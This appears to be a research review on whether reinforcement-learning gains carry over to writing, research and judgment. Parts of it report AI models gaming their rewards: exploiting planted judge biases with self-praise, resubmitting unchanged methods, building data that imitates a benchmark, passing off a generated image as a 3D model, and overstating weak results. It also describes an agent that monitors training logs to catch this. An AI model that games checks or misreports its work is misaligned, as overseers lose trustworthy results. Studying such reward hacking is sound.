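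$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, since the model wrote the answers with the rubric in view. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the model is learning to write without the rubric the way it would with it in view. Across the four main runs, $\Delta$ had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. Under the weak verifier, $\Delta$ stopped improving in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

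In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the best $\Delta$ lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 percentage points across all three model sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the weak verifier's highest score. Using $\Delta$ to decide when to stop therefore saves computing time and prevents a modest loss, but it doesn't extend the useful part of training.

$\Delta$ also can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how closely the model's writing follows that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, $\Delta$ kept improving until near the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

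The same test suggests that this training required little new skill. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model already earned 75% of the medical score from the panel. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score above 38% when the model couldn't see the rubric. Much of what the model learned from RL was apparently which points a rubric was likely to contain.

### Hiding part of the rubric

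In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the rubric harder to exploit by removing a random part of it at every training step. The judge scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. An opening summary that satisfies "well organized" adds nothing to the score when that criterion is removed, but an answer that is better in many ways still scores well. The change needs no extra calls to the judge.

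The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them on prompts not in the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, provided the gold score. In the ordinary medical run with the largest model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%. One pass through the prompts took more than 400 steps, so the decline began before any prompt was repeated, and a larger supply of prompts wouldn't have prevented it.

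These are the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Field | Criteria removed | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly reduced the decline after the peak. Even with half the criteria removed, the science score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout hardly changed the best score, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from it.

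Most of these results come from single runs, so they may be unreliable. Only one setting was repeated. With 4 billion parameters, medical prompts and half the criteria dropped, one run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. That difference between identical runs is as large as any of the gains in medicine. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a removed criterion couldn't keep rewarding the same trick. They report a further gain of 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs. An alternative that gave extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most averaged 27.0 in medicine, lower than using no remedy.

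### Planting a bias and looking for it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a model begins to exploit its judge, which makes it hard to test methods for detecting this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which the judge's bias is known. One judge scores the answer normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. Researchers can then track the normal score and the bonus separately.

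Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In medical answers, it began using blessings at about step 68 and praising itself at step 460. On instruction-following prompts, it began using the favoured words at about step 116 and praising itself at step 478. It first picked up the features that already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with the good work.

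Training with the normal judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard's general prompts, the scores of some exploiting models barely fell. Short experiments can miss such failures. Yin and colleagues' runs had only 60 steps, fewer than the model needed to find even the easiest of these biases, although step counts aren't strictly comparable between setups.

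The team then built an agent that reads the training logs, without access to the separate scores, and compares early answers with later ones. Its best version estimated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average over the six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six. An alarm like this would let developers return to an earlier checkpoint and fix the judge. But each run had one planted bias with a fixed bonus, whereas a real judge has many smaller biases. The agent also only detects exploitation, so someone still has to find a better reward.

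### Repairing the rubric before training

In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find a rubric's omissions in advance, much as builders of RL environments search for loopholes. One agent writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might name Paris but place it in Asia. If a quality judge confirms the fault, another agent revises the rubric to catch it. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

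On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. So rubrics written in one attempt omit things that a model can find when revising them. However, the same language model wrote the bad answers and revised the rubrics, so the rubrics would probably still miss faults that the model couldn't recognize.

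### Whether better judges extend the runway

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs give a rough idea of what a better judge is worth. The strong verifier moved the HealthBench peak from step 200 to step 350 and increased the gain at the peak from 7.8 points to 10.5, about a third more. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would need about five months to afford a run 1.75 times as long:

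$$\frac{\log(350/200)}{\log 4} \approx 0.40 \text{ years}$$

On this evidence, replacing the weak verifier with the strong one would extend the useful part of training by only about five months of compute growth. This estimate comes from one small model in one field, and the strong verifier's score levelled off but did not fall.

However, judges may keep improving. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports more accurate judgments from finer scoring scales, repeated evaluation and splitting criteria into parts. Repeated evaluation, at least, only requires more compute, so developers could spend some of their growing budget on the judge as well as the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found less room for improvement through better instructions. In four of six rounds of adjustments to a judge, changing the content of its rubric brought no progress. The only gain came from fixing the order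 in which the judge wrote its output. The paper recommends making automatic checks the final authority, which isn't possible for the parts of writing or judgment that no program can check.

The medical results suggest that the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used left out part of what makes an answer good, and that this limited training however good the verifier was. On a pessimistic reading, the same is true of any rubric. But the panel noticed the padding and false claims as soon as it judged without the rubric, so models could already recognize what the rubric had left out. Developers could give more weight to faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues propose but didn't test. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, pitfalls written by a model made no difference. Developers could also add an overall judgment to the reward, but a model might learn to exploit that too, by writing short, confident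 answers that leave out important warnings.

Developers can therefore remove more of this limit when at least one available judge recognizes good work. Frontier models can probably tell when a medical answer is padded. But all three judges might prefer the weaker of two research plans, and then neither a stricter verifier nor a repaired rubric would reveal that training was making the model's judgment worse.

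## Writing, research and judgment in recent frontier models

Frontier models now produce open-ended work that people can judge directly, including research papers, stories and freelance projects. It is harder to find out why that work has improved. In the small-model experiments, the researchers knew what each model had trained on. The companies that build frontier models don't disclose this, and they usually change several things between one release and the next. If a new model scores $\Delta S$ points higher than its predecessor on a task without an answer key, then roughly

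$$\Delta S = \Delta_{\text{pretraining}} + \Delta_{\text{transfer}} + \Delta_{\text{direct}} + \Delta_{\text{setup}}$$

The transfer term is the gain from RL on checkable tasks in other fields. The direct term is the gain from training on the task itself or a similar one, perhaps with a rubric or an environment built for it. The setup term is the gain from changes to the software around the model and the budget for each attempt. Outsiders see only the total, so they can't tell how much of a ten-point gain is transfer. It could be all of it or none, and the two cases lead to different forecasts.

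Poor results are easier to interpret. If a frontier model still does a task badly, then everything its developer tried hasn't been enough.

### Two research questions without a score

AI research is a good test of judgment because much of it consists of deciding which experiments are worth running. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Toner is one of the study's co-authors.

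The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. The team stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

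The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents then tested good ideas on small datasets, mostly synthetic or picked by hand, and dropped them when the tests failed. They presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In the personas run, the agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five hours. In the other run, the agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a new one, though it had more than 100 hours left.

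Toner and Leech expected backtracking, among other habits, to carry over from mathematics. The agents did backtrack on a small scale, by rerunning experiments and correcting statistics, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. Learning to backtrack within a proof or a program apparently doesn't automatically extend to decisions about a whole project. The co-authors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or excessive attachment to an early conclusion. The instructions also required a paper, which may have encouraged the agents to write up a negative result.

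AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. One of them, a subagent that saw only the finished PDF, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than doing it, in which case their reviews could serve as a reward. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Also, one of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts.

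The team also gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way. It used its whole budget in just over two days, whereas the first two agents had left more than half of theirs unused.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. No human researcher was given the same question and six days to answer it, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the time limit. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A released model may therefore do worse at research than its training would allow.

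### The same model on research with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also used Opus 4.8, and its agents did much better. They looked for training methods to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and a shared leaderboard, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

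The score combines three to five benchmarks for each fault. If training takes the score on benchmark $b$ from $s_b$ to $t_b$, where 1 is perfect, the method has closed a fraction $c_b$ of the gap, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions:

$$c_b = \frac{t_b - s_b}{1 - s_b} \qquad \text{score} = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 20%, 50% and 80% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 0.43. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

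The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The team paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

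Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so partly reflects luck. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. When every attempt gets a score within hours, trial and error can replace much of the judgment needed to choose a good idea in advance.

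People had already supplied another kind of judgment by choosing the faults and the benchmarks. That choice mattered because agents that optimized a single benchmark didn't find methods that worked more generally. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs it examined. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

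Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. But the studies differed in other ways besides the score. Chen and colleagues' agents started a fresh session for each attempt, which may have kept them from forgetting instructions the way Kirgis and colleagues' agents did over several days. Chen and colleagues' agents also had to beat a baseline, which is a lower standard than making an original contribution to a leading conference.

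*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research without such a score could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, experts easily noticed the errors. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed. A better-written paper with the same faulty reasoning might have been harder to reject.

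### Partial progress behind a failing grade

Successive models might also be getting better at research without yet producing anything a reviewer would accept. In another 2026 experiment, an AI safety researcher tested this on a single task by asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. Each model's program has to train a small neural network to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two automated debaters then take turns revealing pixels to that network, one to support the true digit and the other a false one.

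The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and checked three attempts by each model. On a pass-or-fail basis, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, while all three by GPT-5.6 succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hard parts. Later models wrote nearly complete programs with subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the program treat the two opponents as partners.

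Such a jump is likely because the probabilities of meeting each requirement multiply. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability $q$, it meets all of them with probability $q^{14}$, which is about 4% when $q$ is 0.8, 23% when it is 0.9 and 87% when it is 0.99. The researcher also argues that the task would have looked unsuitable for RL in 2023, because all attempts were so bad that a verifier could hardly have ranked them.

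The experiment is good evidence that pass-or-fail grading can hide progress, but weak evidence that research judgment has been improving unnoticed. Most of the task is programming, and the original paper came out years before most of these models. The researcher could list 14 requirements only because a correct version already existed, and nobody can write such a list in advance for an open question.

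In Kirgis and colleagues' pilot runs, Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing on the same two questions, but the errors of judgment that led to rejection were the same with or without reasoning. To find out whether judgment improves from one generation to the next, researchers would have to give successive models the same unpublished questions and grade judgment separately.

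### Stories judged by experts and by ordinary readers

Apparent progress in fiction depends on who judges it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers trained in creative writing programmes compete with three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. The judges didn't know who had written each piece. When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time. After the models had trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing.

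In this case, training directly on books produced the gain with expert readers. The models' general training, including any transfer from mathematics, hadn't been enough. But the method requires a large body of work in the desired style, so it doesn't show that a model could develop a good style of its own. The split between the judges also means that a company using RL to reward what most users prefer could report steadily rising win rates for fiction that experts still consider poor.

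Model judges are a worse guide than either group of readers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model rate stories on 11 aspects of creativity, again without telling them who wrote each story. The model's scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11 aspects and strongly favoured AI-written stories. On some aspects, the model gave every AI story the same score, even when the stories came from different models. Such a judge can't measure progress between models or provide a useful reward on those aspects.

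RL might even make fiction worse in one respect, by favouring high-scoring outputs and so making stories more predictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used stories from *The New Yorker* and writing workshops to compare professional fiction with that of language models. The models' word choices were significantly more predictable. This alone doesn't show that RL is the cause, because models learn during pretraining which words are likely.

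### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than literary quality, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in most of a series of experiments with 6,923 people. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average change compared with a conversation about something unrelated:

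| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI for another eight hours and saw what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

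The AI's lead came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the advantage depended on fast recall of facts, most of which a model learns in pretraining, so the result is weak evidence that RL taught the models better judgment about people. Still, the restricted AI did as well as elite debaters who had practised against it, so its arguments were also strong.

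In the final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, both compared with an unrelated conversation. In a follow-up months later, the effect on donations was no longer detectable, and the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

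Rewarding a model for changing people's opinions would be dangerous because the developer would have little protection against the model learning to invent facts. The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was saying something false.

### Freelance projects and everyday logistics

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests agents on 240 commissioned projects in 23 fields, including product design, animation and architecture. Each project includes a client's brief and a professional's finished work, and human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports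 that by July 2026, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

The setup changed along with the models. The newer runs used stronger agent software, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added an AI critic that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to use. We therefore can't tell from the published figures how much of the increase came from the model itself. The critic improved the results, whereas AI reviews did little for the research agents. A critic can check the work against a brief, and an agent can add a missing measurement to a floor plan without needing a new idea.

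The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic grader for the project and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it overstated the success of newer ones. It reported success rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, while human evaluators found 6.3% and 8.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this. The automatic grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help compare them, but a model trained against it might learn to produce more such fakes.

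Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this benchmark to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. Many jobs also involve working out what the client needs, which the benchmark mostly leaves out because the client has already decided what to commission.

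Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, included less tidy work in her predictions for 2026. In each of five categories, she chose one task she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about 20%. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two language models. Mathematics was well ahead. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. But she called her harder forecast, that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal, ambiguous because several people doubted that an agent could explain its result well enough. A proof checker rewards a valid proof however badly the model explains it, so one would expect a gap like this if skill at proofs transfers poorly to writing.

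Cotra rated logistics only roughly on track. Her scores compare progress with what she expected, so they don't measure how much each field improved. She couldn't tell whether an agent could yet organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and she considered a wedding for 100 clearly out of reach. She thinks a project of that size would expose agents' lack of reliability and judgment. Organising a wedding also requires suppliers who will deal with an agent and a couple willing to trust it with their money.

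A much larger survey, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks that a language model can do in text. It found that performance improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Leech's view that models had improved hugely only at what developers explicitly trained for, unless developers were training on nearly everything. Both transfer and better pretraining would produce a broad rise, so the survey is stronger evidence against narrow training than for transfer.

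### Pokémon as a case of transfer

A statement on Claude's livestream said that Claude had not been trained directly on Pokémon, and Leech accepted it. Few of the other examples come with such a denial. Claude has since become much better at the games. Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, and Fable 5 finished a remake, FireRed, in June. Anthropic says Fable 5 used only screenshots and minimal supporting software, whereas earlier models had struggled even with helpful tools.

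If the denial is accurate, it rules out direct training for the models it covers, but it predates Fable 5, and Anthropic's description of the FireRed run concerns the supporting software. The denial leaves the other explanations open. Opus 4.6 had been stuck for months in a cave late in the game because it didn't recognise the floor switches that opened the way. Opus 4.7 could see them, so better vision probably mattered more than better reasoning. The developer had also given Opus 4.7 new tools for enlarging parts of the screen and saving screenshots.

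Pretraining also helps, because the internet is full of Pokémon guides. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze had Fable 5 play FireRed from screenshots and told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. It won the first badge in 1,785 turns. But it named an item in its notes 141 turns before the game provided it, and it predicted in its reasoning which creature the rival would choose.

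For a second test, qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, used a fan-made game from January 2026 that is probably missing from the model's training data. Each run lasted 2,000 turns:

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5–3 | about 0.7–1 |
| Mentions of being "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Without a remembered guide, the model made about a third as much progress. It still learned the menus, and after losing a battle it planned a rematch and won. But it walked past a building it needed and couldn't find it again when a task sent it there five hours later. The comparison suggests that memorized guides explain a good part of Claude's success at the official games, though the rest could still be transfer. qingze's conclusion that no special training carried over to the new game goes too far, because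 the new game is built on FireRed, its opening maze is harder, and there was only one run of each game.

### Observations that would isolate transfer

A model is unlikely to have trained directly on new test tasks, such as unpublished research questions and fan-made games. It may still have trained on similar tasks, such as other games, and any improvement could come from better pretraining rather than from transfer of reinforcement learning gains.

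To do that, someone would have to change the pretraining and the RL independently and have people judge the same open-ended work each time. Suppose the RL uses only mathematics and code, all the models get the same brief training in how to answer, and human readers give these scores out of 100:

| | Without RL | With RL on math and code |
|---|---|---|
| Older pretrained model | 20 | 30 |
| Newer pretrained model | 28 | 42 |

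An outsider who saw only the two finished products would observe a gain from 30 to 42. Transfer adds 10 points to the older model and 14 to the newer one, so stronger transfer accounts for only 4 of those 12 points, and better pretraining accounts for the other 8. If both models had gained 10 points from RL, the whole difference would be due to pretraining, even though transfer was substantial in each.

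Researchers can do part of this with open models. Some families, such as OLMo 3 and Qwen3, include a pretrained model, an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* used these three versions to test whether later training affects how models write fiction. But the reasoning version may have trained on more than mathematics and code, so researchers also need the list of training tasks.

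Only the companies that train frontier models have the training records and the versions saved during training. A company could settle much of the question by publishing human ratings of essays and research plans written by versions from several points in an RL run that didn't train on either task. If the ratings rose throughout the run, transfer would be continuing. If they rose early and then leveled off while mathematics scores kept climbing, transfer would have been a one-time gain.

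## Where optimistic and pessimistic forecasts part

Without such ratings, forecasters have to guess how far the gains from RL will spread. Optimists and pessimists disagree only partly about how strong this transfer will be. Many of the forecasts with the shortest timelines concern AI research, and some people think models have poor judgment in most fields but still expect AI to automate that research fairly soon.

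### Models that learn to judge subjective work

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI during 2027 that surpasses people at every task. The scenario was roughly its authors' median guess at the time, although they thought this stage could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is improving its models by March 2027 through iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a model gets more time, more tools or the help of other copies, and the company keeps only its best answers. In the distillation step, the company trains a new model to reach the same results with less time and compute. It can then amplify the new model. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go this way.

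Early versions of the method already worked in mathematics and programming, where a check can identify the best answers. In the scenario, the models then become "sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things", such as the quality of a work product, and the method begins to improve their performance on many other tasks. This is the second of the two ways to extend training beyond mathematics and code, in which developers reward the work directly. The scenario cites no experiment to support this step. In Song and colleagues' tests, larger models were better at recognising their own good answers, but the advantage disappeared after a few rounds of training on their own judgements, and iterated distillation needs many rounds.

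A companion document puts a number on a related assumption. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predict when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their methods starts from the date when AI reaches top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, and adds the time needed to close seven remaining gaps. One of these is the gap between projects that come with tests and projects that come with only a vague description. Professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch made their own estimates:

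| Forecaster | Months to close the feedback gap (80% range) | All seven gaps, sum of medians | Overall median for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 3 (0.5–18) | 33 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 6 (0.8–45) | 43 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | 18.3 (1.7–58) | 75 | 2033 |

The estimates in months assume progress at the 2024 rate. The feedback gap makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 14% of Lifland's and 25% of FutureSearch's. It is the largest of the seven gaps in FutureSearch's forecast and accounts for more than a third of the difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's totals.

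Lifland intuitively expected that an AI able to complete long projects with clear feedback would have little trouble with vaguer ones, since long projects contain many vague subtasks. But he had repeatedly seen benchmark scores rise faster than real-world usefulness, and he worried that AI might keep improving at checkable tasks by trying many things and seeing what works. As evidence for this worry, FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked the automatic score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked it about 3 times.

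Jurkovic's figure is lower than his own reasoning suggests. He estimated the whole gap at 12 to 24 months and expected AI to have closed about half of it by then, which leaves 6 to 12 months. His median was nevertheless 3 months, which he described as mostly an intuitive guess. He also thought RL on easy-to-evaluate tasks might generalise well, which lowered the bottom of his range.

### Rewards that arrive after hours or days

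In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert doubted that developers could simply extend RL to longer and less checkable work. He expected them to keep adding data and fields to current methods, but he treated training on tasks whose results take hours or days to arrive, such as scientific experiments, as a separate problem. At the time, a model wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer when training on math or code. The tasks people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million.

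With a single reward at the end of such an attempt, the algorithm has to assign credit among millions of tokens. Attempts also finish at different times, so the model has often changed by the time a result comes back. Lambert finds some hope in mathematics, where many researchers once expected to need rewards for intermediate steps, but rewarding only the final answer turned out to be enough. He still leans slightly towards pessimism, because difficult tasks usually need many attempts and few are possible when each one is slow. Rarer rewards also give a model more room to raise its score in ways that are hard to detect. He compares the problem to complex robotics, where training a system end to end with RL is not the best available method.

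Toner found it hard to say whether OpenAI's Deep Research was a case of transfer or of better grading. It looks to Lambert like a product built from short skills. He reads OpenAI's description as meaning that RL made the model more reliable at individual steps, such as using a browser, and that prompting and longer running times combined those steps into a report. If so, users get long pieces of work from a model that wasn't trained on the quality of the whole. That would make models more useful but would do little to improve the decisions that span a project, which is where Kirgis and colleagues' research agents failed.

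Jacob Buckman had similar doubts in Barber's early-2025 collection, while Besiroglu and his colleagues at Mechanize later took a more hopeful view of transfer.

### Whether the trend already includes better environments

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought a large increase in RL might cause a jump in AI ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Its tasks are mostly software. A jump might have brought the horizon to eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that the horizon had instead doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than usual, with no very large jump.

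Some readers replied that the companies had scaled up RL with poor environments, so the jump would come once they had good ones. Greenblatt answered in a follow-up post that better environments were already part of the trend. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances that look like breakthroughs to the people working on them. Companies had probably been buying better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and without them progress would have slowed. He expected environments to matter a great deal in the next year or two, but only as one of the advances that would keep the trend going.

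He considered several objections:

- Companies may have begun to care about quality only recently. Greenblatt replied that the effort would come from other work that was nearly as valuable, so the overall rate would change little.
- AI may soon build good environments itself. He expected AI to help people build mediocre ones first, so the effect would arrive gradually.
- Companies may be botching their largest training runs. He thought they always would, since each run uses a new scale or new hardware. Even wasting three-quarters of the compute would cost only about half a year of progress.
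- OpenAI may have found a much better way to verify proofs, as its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad suggested. Greenblatt thought this might help with the parts of programming that tests don't cover, such as writing clear code, but he doubted it would matter much outside mathematics.

A reader also objected that METR's trend was too short and noisy to extend with confidence, and that it didn't measure what people care about most. The second point matters for transfer because METR's tasks are mostly software with clear success criteria. RL environments for sales or accounting could therefore make models much more useful in offices without affecting the trend. Greenblatt's argument is a good reason not to expect a sudden jump on METR's tasks, but it includes no estimate for fields the trend doesn't cover.

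### Twenty times longer on tasks that are easy to check

By April 2026, Greenblatt thought he had underestimated AI on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that public models as of March 1 had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on these tasks. He had expected the horizon to be about 4 times longer than on METR's tasks, but now estimated that it was about 20 times longer and considered well over 100 times plausible.

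His explanation is that a cheap check helps twice. Developers can use it as a reward in training, and the finished model can also use it while working. The model writes a set of tests, fixes whatever fails and repeats this for as long as its budget lasts. It often makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they do lasting damage. This led him to divide tasks into three kinds:

1. tasks that the model can easily check itself;
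2. tasks that developers can check for training, but that the model can't easily check while working;
3. tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Greenblatt thought performance differed much more between the first and second kinds than between the second and third. On this view, models do better on checkable work more because they can check it as they go than because they were rewarded for it in training. Training on the first kind could then transfer quite well to the third, but the results would still look poor because the model has no tests to help it find its mistakes.

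He had tried this with software that ran many AI agents together. Two of the projects would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work each. After an hour or two of written guidance from him, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. In one case, the result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects and fell short in others. On a difficult AI research task whose results were easy to check, the agents made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time adjusting details and were bad at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue.

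Greenblatt calls the missing ability taste or judgment, meaning good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He found models' taste quite poor in many fields, especially those where RL is difficult. He thought it was improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks and didn't transfer well between fields. His tentative explanation is that taste comes either from RL in the same field or from pretraining, which he estimated was improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Poor taste was the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small safety research projects. The agents could complete relatively straightforward pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, partly because he had them make up for poor choices by doing far more work than necessary.

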